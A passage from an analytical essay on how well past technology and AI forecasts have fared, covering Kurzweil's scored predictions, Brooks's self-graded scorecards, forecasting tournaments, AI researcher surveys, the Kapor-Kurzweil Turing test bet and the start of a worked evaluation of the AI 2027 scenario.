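This is a fair reply to someone who says that a thing will never happen, but it doesn't suit the purpose he gives for forecasting. In the same report he explains that he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. An inventor could go bankrupt in 2029 if customers don't arrive until 2033.

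Extra time also helps a forecaster far more often than it hurts. Most of Kurzweil's predictions say that something will exist or be common, and as Armstrong points out, such predictions tend to stay true once they have come true. If technology keeps advancing, Kurzweil's score for 2009 will keep rising as people rescore it. Armstrong gave the predictions judged by the first panel until the end of 2011 to come true, because he suspected that Kurzweil had squeezed many of them into a round ten years. He asked the second panel, which was working in the spring of 2020, to judge the world as it was in 2019. The pandemic had just moved most classes and meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted for 2019, so an extra year would have turned two misses into hits.

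Some readers of the results suspected that Kurzweil is usually right but early. One gave a 15 percent chance that his predictions for 2019 would mostly be true by 2029, which would fit a constant delay of ten years, and a 25 percent chance that they would mostly be true by 2039, which would fit everything taking twice as long as he said. A constant ten-year delay would move his date for the singularity from 2045 to 2055. Doubling the time from 2005, when he made that forecast, would move it to 2085. Armstrong doubted that the errors followed either pattern.

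### What "commonly" means

The book predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be "commonly used" in 2009. When the blogger questioned this, Kurzweil replied that many if not most chips being made then were three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum describes them as a niche product at the time, used in some memory and image sensors. In his later report, Kurzweil stood by the prediction but limited it to two kinds of chip, image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He also cited a forecast that chips made with a leading stacking method would reach 6 percent of the market by 2015.

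Kurzweil also predicted that telephones that translate speech would be commonly used. He concedes that nobody could buy one in June 2009, but points out that translation apps came out later that year and that one became Japan's most popular iPhone app within days of its launch there. He argues that he predicted common use, not that everyone would have one. He also interpreted the word "computer" freely when defending his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He counted the printer on the desk to get close to twelve, and added that a processor with several cores contains several computers.

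Armstrong told his panel to settle such cases by asking what a reader in 1999 would have imagined. That reader would not have pictured a printer as a computer worn around the body. Armstrong also told the panel not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, but not to mark him down for obvious predictions either, so "Computers will get faster" counted as true.

Luu distrusts the judges because many came from LessWrong, an internet forum whose members, in his view, often approve of claims that are plainly wrong. Others thought the volunteers might be too harsh, since people who don't know about the latest products will report that those products don't exist. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong had scored ten randomly chosen paragraphs himself and found five at least weakly true. A reader who scored the same ten found one or two, and attributed the difference to Armstrong's rule of accepting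 a paragraph if most of it was right.

Forecasters tend to give themselves high scores. Another professional futurist rated 66 percent of the forecasts he had helped to make in the 1990s as correct and a further 22 percent as essentially correct. Outsiders are more critical. Alex Knapp of *Forbes*, for example, found most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 wrong, as The New Atlantis reported. Kurzweil is right that critics can mislead by picking out a handful of failures, but both of Armstrong's panels avoided this problem by scoring a complete list.

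### Kurzweil's hits and misses by subject

The verdicts on individual predictions are more useful than the totals, because they show what kinds of things Kurzweil can foresee. The table gives examples from the published scores and from his own report.

| Subject | Right, or nearly | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A trillion calculations a second for $1,000 by 2009 | Brain-level computing for $4,000 by 2019 |
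| Design of computers | Lighter portable computers, most small devices without moving parts | Chips made of carbon nanotubes, almost no cables |
| Software | A computer beats the world chess champion by 1998, people give computers spoken commands | Most text written by speech recognition in 2009 |
| Virtual reality | – | Fully convincing artificial touch widely available by 2019 |
| Society | Privacy is a major political issue, poverty persists | Computers do most of the driving by 2019 |
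| Medicine | Cochlear implants in wide use by 2019 | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 |

Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were most accurate about computing power, as his theory implies they should be. His twenty-year predictions about it were much less accurate. He expected $4,000 to buy 20 quadrillion calculations a second in 2019. At the price of the V100 chips that Carlsmith used as his example, $4,000 bought several hundred times less, because the doubling time did not shrink as Kurzweil had assumed.

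The panel judging the predictions for 2019 gave its highest marks to the predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major issue despite strong encryption, both of which said a problem would continue. Armstrong defends the underclass prediction, because many people in 1999 expected technology to bring great social improvements. All five predictions that every judge marked false were about virtual reality and artificial touch. The predictions were generally weak on adoption, since many of the devices they described existed in 2019 but few people used them.

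Few of his medical predictions came true. He was right about cochlear implants, but Luu found that their use had kept growing at the same slow, steady rate as before 1999. His bolder medical predictions failed, including computer-controlled walking for people with spinal injuries.

Critics had long considered software the weakest part of Kurzweil's argument. But a reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and had done much better on software. Live captions and usable translation apps had arrived only in the previous few years, and the speech and translation methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Kurzweil had predicted similar tools for 2009, about a decade too early, because neural networks transformed speech recognition and translation only after 2012.

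### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether long-range forecasts should be taken seriously, since his organisation relied on some of them, including Cotra's. In 2022 he commissioned the research firm Arb to score predictions that the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made outside their fiction. Arb's staff collected predictions about dates that had passed, marked each as right, wrong or in between (ambiguous or a near miss), and offered a reward for finding mistakes in their marking.

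| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 4 | 19 | 7 | 17% | 13% |

Karnofsky used the higher of the two hit rates and concluded that the record of past futurists was "fine". He rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", judging his predictions too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He also argued that present-day forecasters should do better than these writers, because the writers gave no probabilities and little reasoning, while his colleagues had spent thousands of hours on their reports.

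Luu thinks that Karnofsky was too generous at every step. He argues that near misses should count as misses, and that some of the passages Arb marked right are not predictions at all. One is a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Another is a statement that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, which would be true whatever happened. He is right about these examples, though he does not say how many of the 156 passages marked right have the same fault. Arb itself reports that the predictions are usually very vague, so the hit rates in the table are not comparable with Luu's.

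His other complaint is about the panel for 2019. Karnofsky read its 12 percent as the share of Kurzweil's predictions that were true, but it is the share of all votes that were "true". The figure would also be 12 percent if, for every prediction, 12 percent of the judges had voted "true" and the other 88 percent "false". Luu prefers to average each prediction's votes, which run from 1 for true to 5 for false, and round to the nearest mark. Only three of the 105 predictions then count as true, or 3 percent.

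Luu's method has the opposite fault. If 24 of 34 judges call a prediction true and the other ten call it false, the average is 2.2, so it is rated only "weakly true" even though 70 percent of the judges accepted it without reservation. Averaging pushes results towards the middle from both ends, and under the same rule only 32 of the 105 predictions count as false. Luu also objects that the volunteers could skip questions, which would distort the totals. This is a serious problem for the 2009 panel, whose 531 judgements amount to about three per statement. In the later panel, 24 of the 34 judges scored every prediction, and excluding the rest made almost no difference.

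### Luu's futurists

Luu wanted to know which methods of prediction work. To avoid choosing the sample himself, he took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for predictions old enough to judge. Only three futurists had made enough clear predictions for him to calculate an accuracy rate: Kurzweil (7 percent), the business writer Patrick Dixon (10 percent) and the physicist Michio Kaku (3 percent). Kaku had called Kurzweil's predictions preposterous and claimed that his own were sounder because he had interviewed more than 150 scientists. Others on the list, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, wrote so vaguely that Luu gave them no score.

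Luu had nobody accurate to compare the futurists with, so he chose a comparison group from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about the software industry in 2004, and Luu scored them four and a half out of nine. The economist Bryan Caplan says he has won all 23 of his settled public bets. Luu also read internal memos from Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, which set no dates but describe in detail how the internet would develop.

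Luu uses this comparison to list the traits of accurate and inaccurate forecasters. The accurate ones (apart from Caplan) knew their subject in depth and examined their own mistakes closely. Yegge, for example, thought that Luu and other readers had graded him too generously. The inaccurate ones applied one or two big ideas to everything, were very sure of themselves, and treated technology as a cure for problems with other causes. Dixon, one of them, correctly predicted that telephone lines would get cheaper, but concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly.

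The evidence for these traits is weaker than the contrast between 7 and 50 percent suggests. Luu admits that choosing successful forecasters from memory may introduce biases, since people remember the ones who turned out to be right. Yegge was writing about his own industry and mostly looking five to ten years ahead, while most of the Kurzweil predictions that Luu scored were for twenty years ahead and ranged from medicine to the arts. Luu also judged each person's understanding after he knew the results. However, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's much larger research on forecasters reached similar conclusions, and Luu wrote nearly all of his study before reading it. Inside knowledge is not enough for accurate forecasting. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had access to information as good as his predecessors had, but said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

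### Larger and older collections

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. It included pocket telephones, months-long human hibernation and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Richard Albright had a panel score the list in 2002. The panel judged that fewer than half of the predictions had come true in time, but that about 80 percent of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed the higher success rate in that field to long, steady trends in the cost and capacity of the underlying technology.

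Kahn and Wiener made predictions up to 33 years ahead, so this is good evidence that people can sometimes foresee developments in computing a generation in advance. It also fits the pattern in Kurzweil's record. However, the predictions about computers and communications were mostly that a certain kind of device or service would exist, which is much easier to predict than how intelligent machines will be or how they will affect society.

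In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues compared a broad collection of technology forecasts with what had happened and tested whether any of nine attributes were related to accuracy. Only time horizon and method had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate if they had shorter horizons or used quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest share of events that eventually took place, so expert opinion seemed better for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the reason could not be determined from the data. Forecasts were too early about as often as they were too late, so futurists' tendency to predict events too early does not extend to technology forecasting in general.

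A newer kind of scoring measures how fast a forecast is coming true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared that scenario's figures for 2025 with measured progress and found that AI had advanced at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, something predicted to take two years would take three. This is more informative than a count of hits because it shows how far off a forecast was. The method works only for measurable quantities, and the forecasters were scoring their own predictions, as Kurzweil did in his report.

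### Why a hit rate needs a measure of difficulty

A forecaster can reach a hit rate of 100 percent by predicting only near-certainties, such as that the sun will rise. Caplan's 23 wins are more impressive than that, but he mostly waits until someone makes an extreme claim and then bets against it. He won one bet after offering odds of 100 to 1. He won another, that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, by a single month. Luu points out that this method can't reveal a big change until the change is already very likely.

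Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse. His admirers argue that 7 or 24 percent is a good score for predictions as bold as his, but a forecaster deserves credit for boldness only if some of the bold predictions come true.

It is hard to judge in hindsight how difficult a prediction was, because things that happened seem to have been obvious. Kurzweil's best-known success is his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to worldwide networks of libraries and information services. About two million people had internet access that year. But IEEE Spectrum points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million home terminals for tasks such as looking up telephone numbers, and that novelists and film-makers had imagined a networked society. The prediction was right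 and useful, though less original than Kurzweil's admirers suppose.

The best measure of a prediction's difficulty would be the probability that well-informed people gave it at the time. If they gave each of ten predictions a 90 percent chance, they would have expected nine hits, so a forecaster who got nine showed no special skill. If they gave each of ten independent predictions a 10 percent chance, a forecaster without special insight would get four or more right only about once in eighty tries. A hit rate of 40 percent can therefore be much better evidence of skill than one of 90 percent.

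Nobody collected such probabilities in 1999. One reader of Armstrong's results remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book at school, but had left the copy at home. Arb's staff rated the difficulty of each prediction on a five-point scale, from things that were already generally known to things that no existing trend pointed to, but they did this decades later, knowing which predictions had come true. Another reader of Armstrong's work suggested showing some judges the opposite of each prediction as a simple check. If most judges accept both "cables are disappearing" and "cables are not disappearing", the wording is vague enough to fit either outcome.

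Counting predictions can also exaggerate the evidence, because sixty related predictions are much weaker evidence than sixty independent ones. Kurzweil's predictions about laptops, supercomputers and wearable devices all depend partly on the price of computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, a forecaster could make a thousand predictions about computer speed, one for each minute, and get them all right or all wrong.

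### Probabilities and the Brier score

Modern forecasting tournaments avoid some of these problems by asking for probabilities. Scorers can then check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events to which he gives a 70 percent chance take place. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

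Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). Suppose a forecaster gives three events chances of 90, 60 and 20 percent, and only the first happens. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, so the score is 0.41 / 3, or about 0.14. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

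The score rewards confidence in forecasts that turn out right and heavily penalises confidence in those that turn out wrong, so forecasters do best by stating what they really believe. But a forecaster who answers only easy questions will still get a good score, which is why tournaments give everyone the same questions.

Kurzweil wrote that things "will" happen in his predictions for 2009 and 2019 and gave no probabilities, so a scorer would have to invent them to calculate a Brier score. If "will" means 100 percent, each miss scores 1 and each hit scores 0, so a hit rate of 42 percent gives 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 percent. If "will" means 60 percent, the same hit rate gives 0.28, close to that baseline. The result therefore depends mainly on the scorer's guess about how sure Kurzweil was. Kahn and Wiener were somewhat clearer, calling their hundred innovations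 "very likely". Fewer than half arrived by 2000, so if they meant a chance of 80 percent or more, they were badly overconfident, even though they did well on computers.

The bet with Kapor is one of the few places where readers can put a number on Kurzweil's confidence. Someone who accepts an even-money bet presumably thinks he has a better than even chance of winning. If a computer passes the test by the end of 2029, a forecaster who gave it 95 percent will score 0.0025 on that question, and one who gave it 55 percent will score about 0.2. But one result can't show whether the events a forecaster rates at 95 percent happen 95 percent of the time.

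## How critics and expert panels have fared

Sceptics are harder to score than futurists because few of them give dates. One exception is Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and used to run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He first graded the list in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and has promised to keep grading it until 2050.

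### Brooks's reasons and his dates

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), published a few months before the list, Brooks explained why he thought most AI forecasts were wrong. One of the sins is to confuse performance with competence. A person who can label a photograph "people playing frisbee in the park" can also say roughly how far a frisbee flies and whether people eat them, but a program that produces the same label may be unable to answer either question. Another sin is to extend an exponential trend without asking what drives it. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled about once a year until 2007, when it reached 160 gigabytes. Ten more doublings would have taken it to about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. But 160 gigabytes was already enough for most people's music, and the top iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes.

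The forecasting sin that did most to shape Brooks's own predictions is overestimating how quickly people put new technology to use. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) distinguishes the speed of new research ideas from the speeds of hype, large-scale deployment and economy-wide change. He thinks forecasters often go wrong by assuming that these speeds are all the same.

Brooks's tables contain 53 dates. Of these, 36 are labelled "no earlier than" and six are labelled "not in my lifetime", which for Brooks means not before 2050. Only ten are deadlines by which something will happen. A "no earlier than" prediction comes true even if nothing happens, so Brooks benefits from any delay, including one he did not foresee, and loses nothing if the technology arrives thirty years after his date. Kurzweil, by contrast, benefits from every extra year that a scorer allows him.

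| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo served five in 2025 | Held |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Held |
| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this in San Francisco | Disputed |
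| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 | Disputed |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory, in use | 2025 | Brooks says it has not arrived | Disputed |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by January 2026 | Held |
| Two US companies have launched people into orbit | By 2022 | The second did so in 2024 | Failed |
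| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | By 2026 | Both companies have paused flights | Failed |

### The self-driving cars

Brooks's predictions about cars look best when compared with the industry's. He collected twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017 about when self-driving cars would arrive. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. He cites estimates that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had about 1,800 cars across its five cities in August 2025. It planned to add five more cities in 2026.

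Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach fifty of the hundred largest US cities before 2028. In his summer 2026 post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared this prediction correct ahead of the deadline, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year to prove him wrong. He graded himself fairly here. His prediction was about cars that drive themselves entirely, but he agreed to count services whose staff help the cars remotely, which made the prediction easier to disprove.

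He is less strict about the taxi that could pick people up and drop them off anywhere. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years before the date he had predicted. He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", rather than mark the prediction wrong. It covers achievements that look like the predicted one but differ from what everyone had expected. His reason is that Waymo's cars rely on human help. During a power cut in December 2025, many of them stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the junctions while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go.

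The help is real, but a reader in 2018 would probably have pictured an empty driver's seat and a car that comes when called. By the standard Armstrong set for Kurzweil's judges, Brooks was too pessimistic. His original note gives him a better defence, because it said the service should match what Uber could already do, and Waymo's cars choose where to collect him and rarely stop right at his house. Even so, he no longer treats the question as open, since his count of 19 remaining predictions is correct only if it excludes this one.

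### The next big thing

Brooks predicted that something beyond deep learning would become the generally accepted next big thing in AI between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published the idea. He counts language models as a success, though he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing. The timing was excellent, since they became the big thing in 2023 and the paper behind them dates from 2017. But language models are deep neural networks, as Brooks explains in the same scorecard, so the prediction fails on a strict reading like Luu's, under which Kurzweil can't count a printer as a computer worn on the body.

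Brooks judges himself more harshly on conversation. He had expected an agent that keeps track of long-term context to be in use by 2025, and now says he was too optimistic, because a language model retains only the text in its current input. A lenient judge could count this forecast as correct, since ChatGPT has been able to save notes about its users since 2024, but Brooks wants a system that keeps learning and has something closer to a memory of events.

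Most of his other wrong predictions were also too optimistic. He now calls his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, although SpaceX's own dates were much earlier. The main development that outpaced his expectations was the Falcon 9, SpaceX's reusable rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his list and 582 times eight years later, which he calculates as growth of 38 percent a year. He had made no prediction about it, so it did not affect his score, but engineers deployed this complicated hardware much faster than he thought they could.

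### What the tournament forecasters expected

Expert panels give probabilities, so their forecasts are easier to score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the institute's 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI or climate, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

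| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, those probabilities would give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, against 0.25 for a constant 50 percent. The four achievements were far from independent, because better language models contributed to all four. The superforecasters therefore made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones, and the experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree. If the achievements had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have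 implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.32 million tonnes that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. A general bias against technological progress therefore can't explain why both groups underestimated AI.

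Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule either.

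The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts on AI. In a 2026 report on the panel's views of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. In spring 2026, the median expert forecast that AGI would arrive in 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition was demanding, requiring the AI to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone who underestimates benchmark scores is probably wrong about other things too, so the finding is some reason to expect an earlier date. How much earlier is unclear, because nobody knows what benchmark score would correspond to AGI under that definition.

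### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at the main AI conferences for their own forecasts. The table gives the year by which they collectively saw a 50 percent chance of each outcome.

| Survey | People who answered | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
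| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The estimated date for tasks hardly changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in the next year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Such a large change in one year is a reason to have little confidence in either the old estimate or the new one.

The choice of question matters even more. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the researchers' date for every job was 69 years later than their date for every task. They answered the question about occupations after questions about particular jobs, including one that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a specific, difficult job may have pushed their answers later, or the word "task" may have made them picture something small. A newspaper could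 truthfully report from this survey that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people in about 25 years or in about 90, depending on which question it cited.

A third wording choice also shifts the results. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a given number of years. The second group's answers implied later dates. Grace and colleagues combined both sets of answers, so the published median depends partly on how many people received each version.

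Some of the forecasts in the 2016 survey can now be checked. The researchers expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do so by about 2023. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050, but DeepSeek's reported score on the 2024 exam would have beaten every human entrant. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could by then.

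### Dates that moved later

Forecasts have not always been too late. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, the median date for the first general AI system moved decades earlier in the early 2020s and stood at 2031 around the end of 2024. By July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, despite a year and a half of rapid progress.

The change is clearer for an easier target, which Metaculus calls "weakly general" AI. In early 2024 the median forecast for its arrival was about 2026, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. After more than two years, the forecast arrival was still about two years away.

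Part of the delay may come from the question itself. It requires a single system to do several unrelated things, including playing an old video game and passing a Turing test of the kind once used to award a now-discontinued prize. AI companies have little reason to attempt this, so the forecasters may partly be predicting when someone will try. Medians also move when different people take part. Still, forecasters who watched the same progress as the tournament participants erred in the opposite direction.

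### Kapor against Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Kapor on the Turing test runs until the end of 2029. According to Business Insider, the stake is $20,000 and the bet was the first on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. The loser's money goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains in detail, ask for much more than a short chat. Three judges exchange typed messages with four candidates, one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each candidate, which makes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent a life story. The computer then has to do two things:

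- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- achieve a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A machine that imitated humans perfectly could still fail the second part by chance, because judges who could not tell the candidates apart would rank them at random. The judges must be people without machine-enhanced intelligence, so they could not ask another AI for help. Kurzweil and Kapor both sit on the three-member committee that appoints the judges, and they choose the third member together.

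Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argues that human experience depends on having a body, senses and emotions. A computer has none of these, so a clever judge could expose it by asking about them. He adds that people learn mainly from experience and never write down most of what they learn, so a machine that had read a whole library would still lack that knowledge. He also objects that Kurzweil merely assumes that processing information is all a mind does.

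In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil accepts that people are embodied but says that machines will have bodies too, both real and virtual. Neither man predicted language models, which have no bodies and learned mostly from text, the method Kapor expected to fail. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time.

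Kapor may be right that most human knowledge is unwritten, but the judges in his bet see only text. The computer has to produce what a person would write about a toothache or a first day at school, and people have written a great deal about both. His best remaining chance of winning is the length of the interviews. In two hours, an expert can ask trick questions, return to earlier answers and look for inconsistencies. A five-minute test is weak evidence of how a model would perform under that questioning.

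Kurzweil's bet is still open. He did not claim victory when the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85 percent chance of winning. A related Metaculus question asked when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. The median forecast was April 2029, but forecasters put a quarter of the probability after December 2033, which leaves at most a 75 percent chance of a pass by the end of 2029. The two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because the tests differ in detail and different people answered, but the gap suggests that the 85 percent is a rough figure.

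### Software, robots and adoption

The doubters' largest errors were about what software can do. Tournament forecasters and AI researchers badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer and developers can train a model on huge numbers of problems. Critics of Kurzweil who cited speech recognition and protein folding as hard problems made the same kind of mistake.

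The doubters have done better at predicting adoption. Electric cars have spread in the United States even more slowly than Brooks expected. Brooks also mentions a 2022 forecast that electric air taxis would earn $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, but they earned nothing. He was too cautious mainly about the Falcon 9 and Waymo's service in San Francisco.

Several of the predictions that held were about capability, so doubters have reason to question engineers' claims about capability as well as the speed of adoption. No laboratory had shown a robot that could find its way around a cluttered home with steps, and Brooks knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks involved in caring for a frail person, such as helping someone out of bed. Companies sold no such machines because they had none to sell, not because customers were slow to buy. The evidence fits a division between software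 and physical work somewhat better than one between capability and deployment.

This evidence is thin, though, because the two records come from different people answering different kinds of question. Brooks chose to predict robots and cars, which he knows well, while the tournament's questions were mainly about benchmarks, not about how many people would use AI at work. If Brooks had given dates in 2018 for mathematics competitions, he might have done as badly as the superforecasters.

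Very few long-range doubts can be tested yet. Brooks has 19 predictions left, none dated before 2030. One concerns a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog, which he does not expect before 2048. In the tournament, experts gave a 9 percent chance and superforecasters 1 percent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Allen and Greaves were writing about 2045 and the end of the century. Dreyfus's doubts about chess were proved wrong only after more than thirty years.

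Sceptics who predict only a year ahead can build up a record faster. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and he does not expect AGI in 2026 or 2027. However, predicting that something big will not happen next year is usually safe, and a person can be right every year before it happens.

Some doubts can only be scored as successes, because nobody would be left to record a failure. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying $250 to a man who will repay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. It is his second such bet, after one with Yudkowsky in 2017, and in both cases the other man expects AI to be the cause. Winning both would add two more successes to Caplan's record. He scoffs at the idea that the world will end, but the terms show only that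 he thinks survival is more likely than not, since a double-or-nothing bet is worthwhile at any chance above 50 percent, ignoring interest.

A good short-term record doesn't yet help to choose between long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100, including those that AI might cause.

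## How to evaluate a singularity forecast, with a worked case

A reader can test a new singularity forecast without waiting for its date. The reader first restates the claim so that a judge could call it true or false, lists its premises, and marks each one as a measurement, an extrapolation or a judgment. The reader then varies the premise that most affects the date, weighs the forecaster's record and interests, and names results due soon that should raise or lower confidence in the forecast.

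*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) suits a worked case because the group behind it published its model and code and has since corrected both in public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the group, which is called the AI Futures Project. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than any of its engineers. AI then takes over the company's research and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Within another year or two it has automated the economy, and in one of the two endings it kills everyone.

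### A claim that a judge could settle

A scenario with hundreds of details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so a fair test should concentrate on the main event and its date. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is an unlikely one.

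*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a research supplement to the scenario, defines the main event, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". An AI meets the definition if a company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run thirty copies for every research engineer on its staff, with each copy doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. This is precise, but the company might keep such a system secret, so the restated claim needs evidence that outsiders can obtain, such as an auditor's report.

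Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does the same for a vaguer forecast. It turns a definition of "powerful AI" from an essay by Anthropic's chief executive into a prediction that could be proved false, and sets out what would have to happen first for it to come true.

The claim also needs a probability. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. These statements are compatible, because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still put most of the probability after it. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so he thought it had less than an even chance of arriving by the scenario's date. If the predicted events don't happen in 2027, that will count against the forecast,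 but less than the title suggests.

### Measured, extrapolated or judged

The table lists the main premises with their values in April 2025. Task lengths are in working time, where a year is about 2,000 hours.

| Premise | Value | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time | 15 minutes | Measured |
| Time for that length to double | 4.5 months | Extrapolated from figures between 2.5 and 7 months |
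| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 40 to 45% likely | Judged |
| Task length that a superhuman coder must manage | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judged |
| Such a coder greatly speeds up AI research | – | Judged |
| Faster AI research soon yields AI that beats experts at everything | – | Judged |
| No catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or supply crisis | – | Condition of the forecast |

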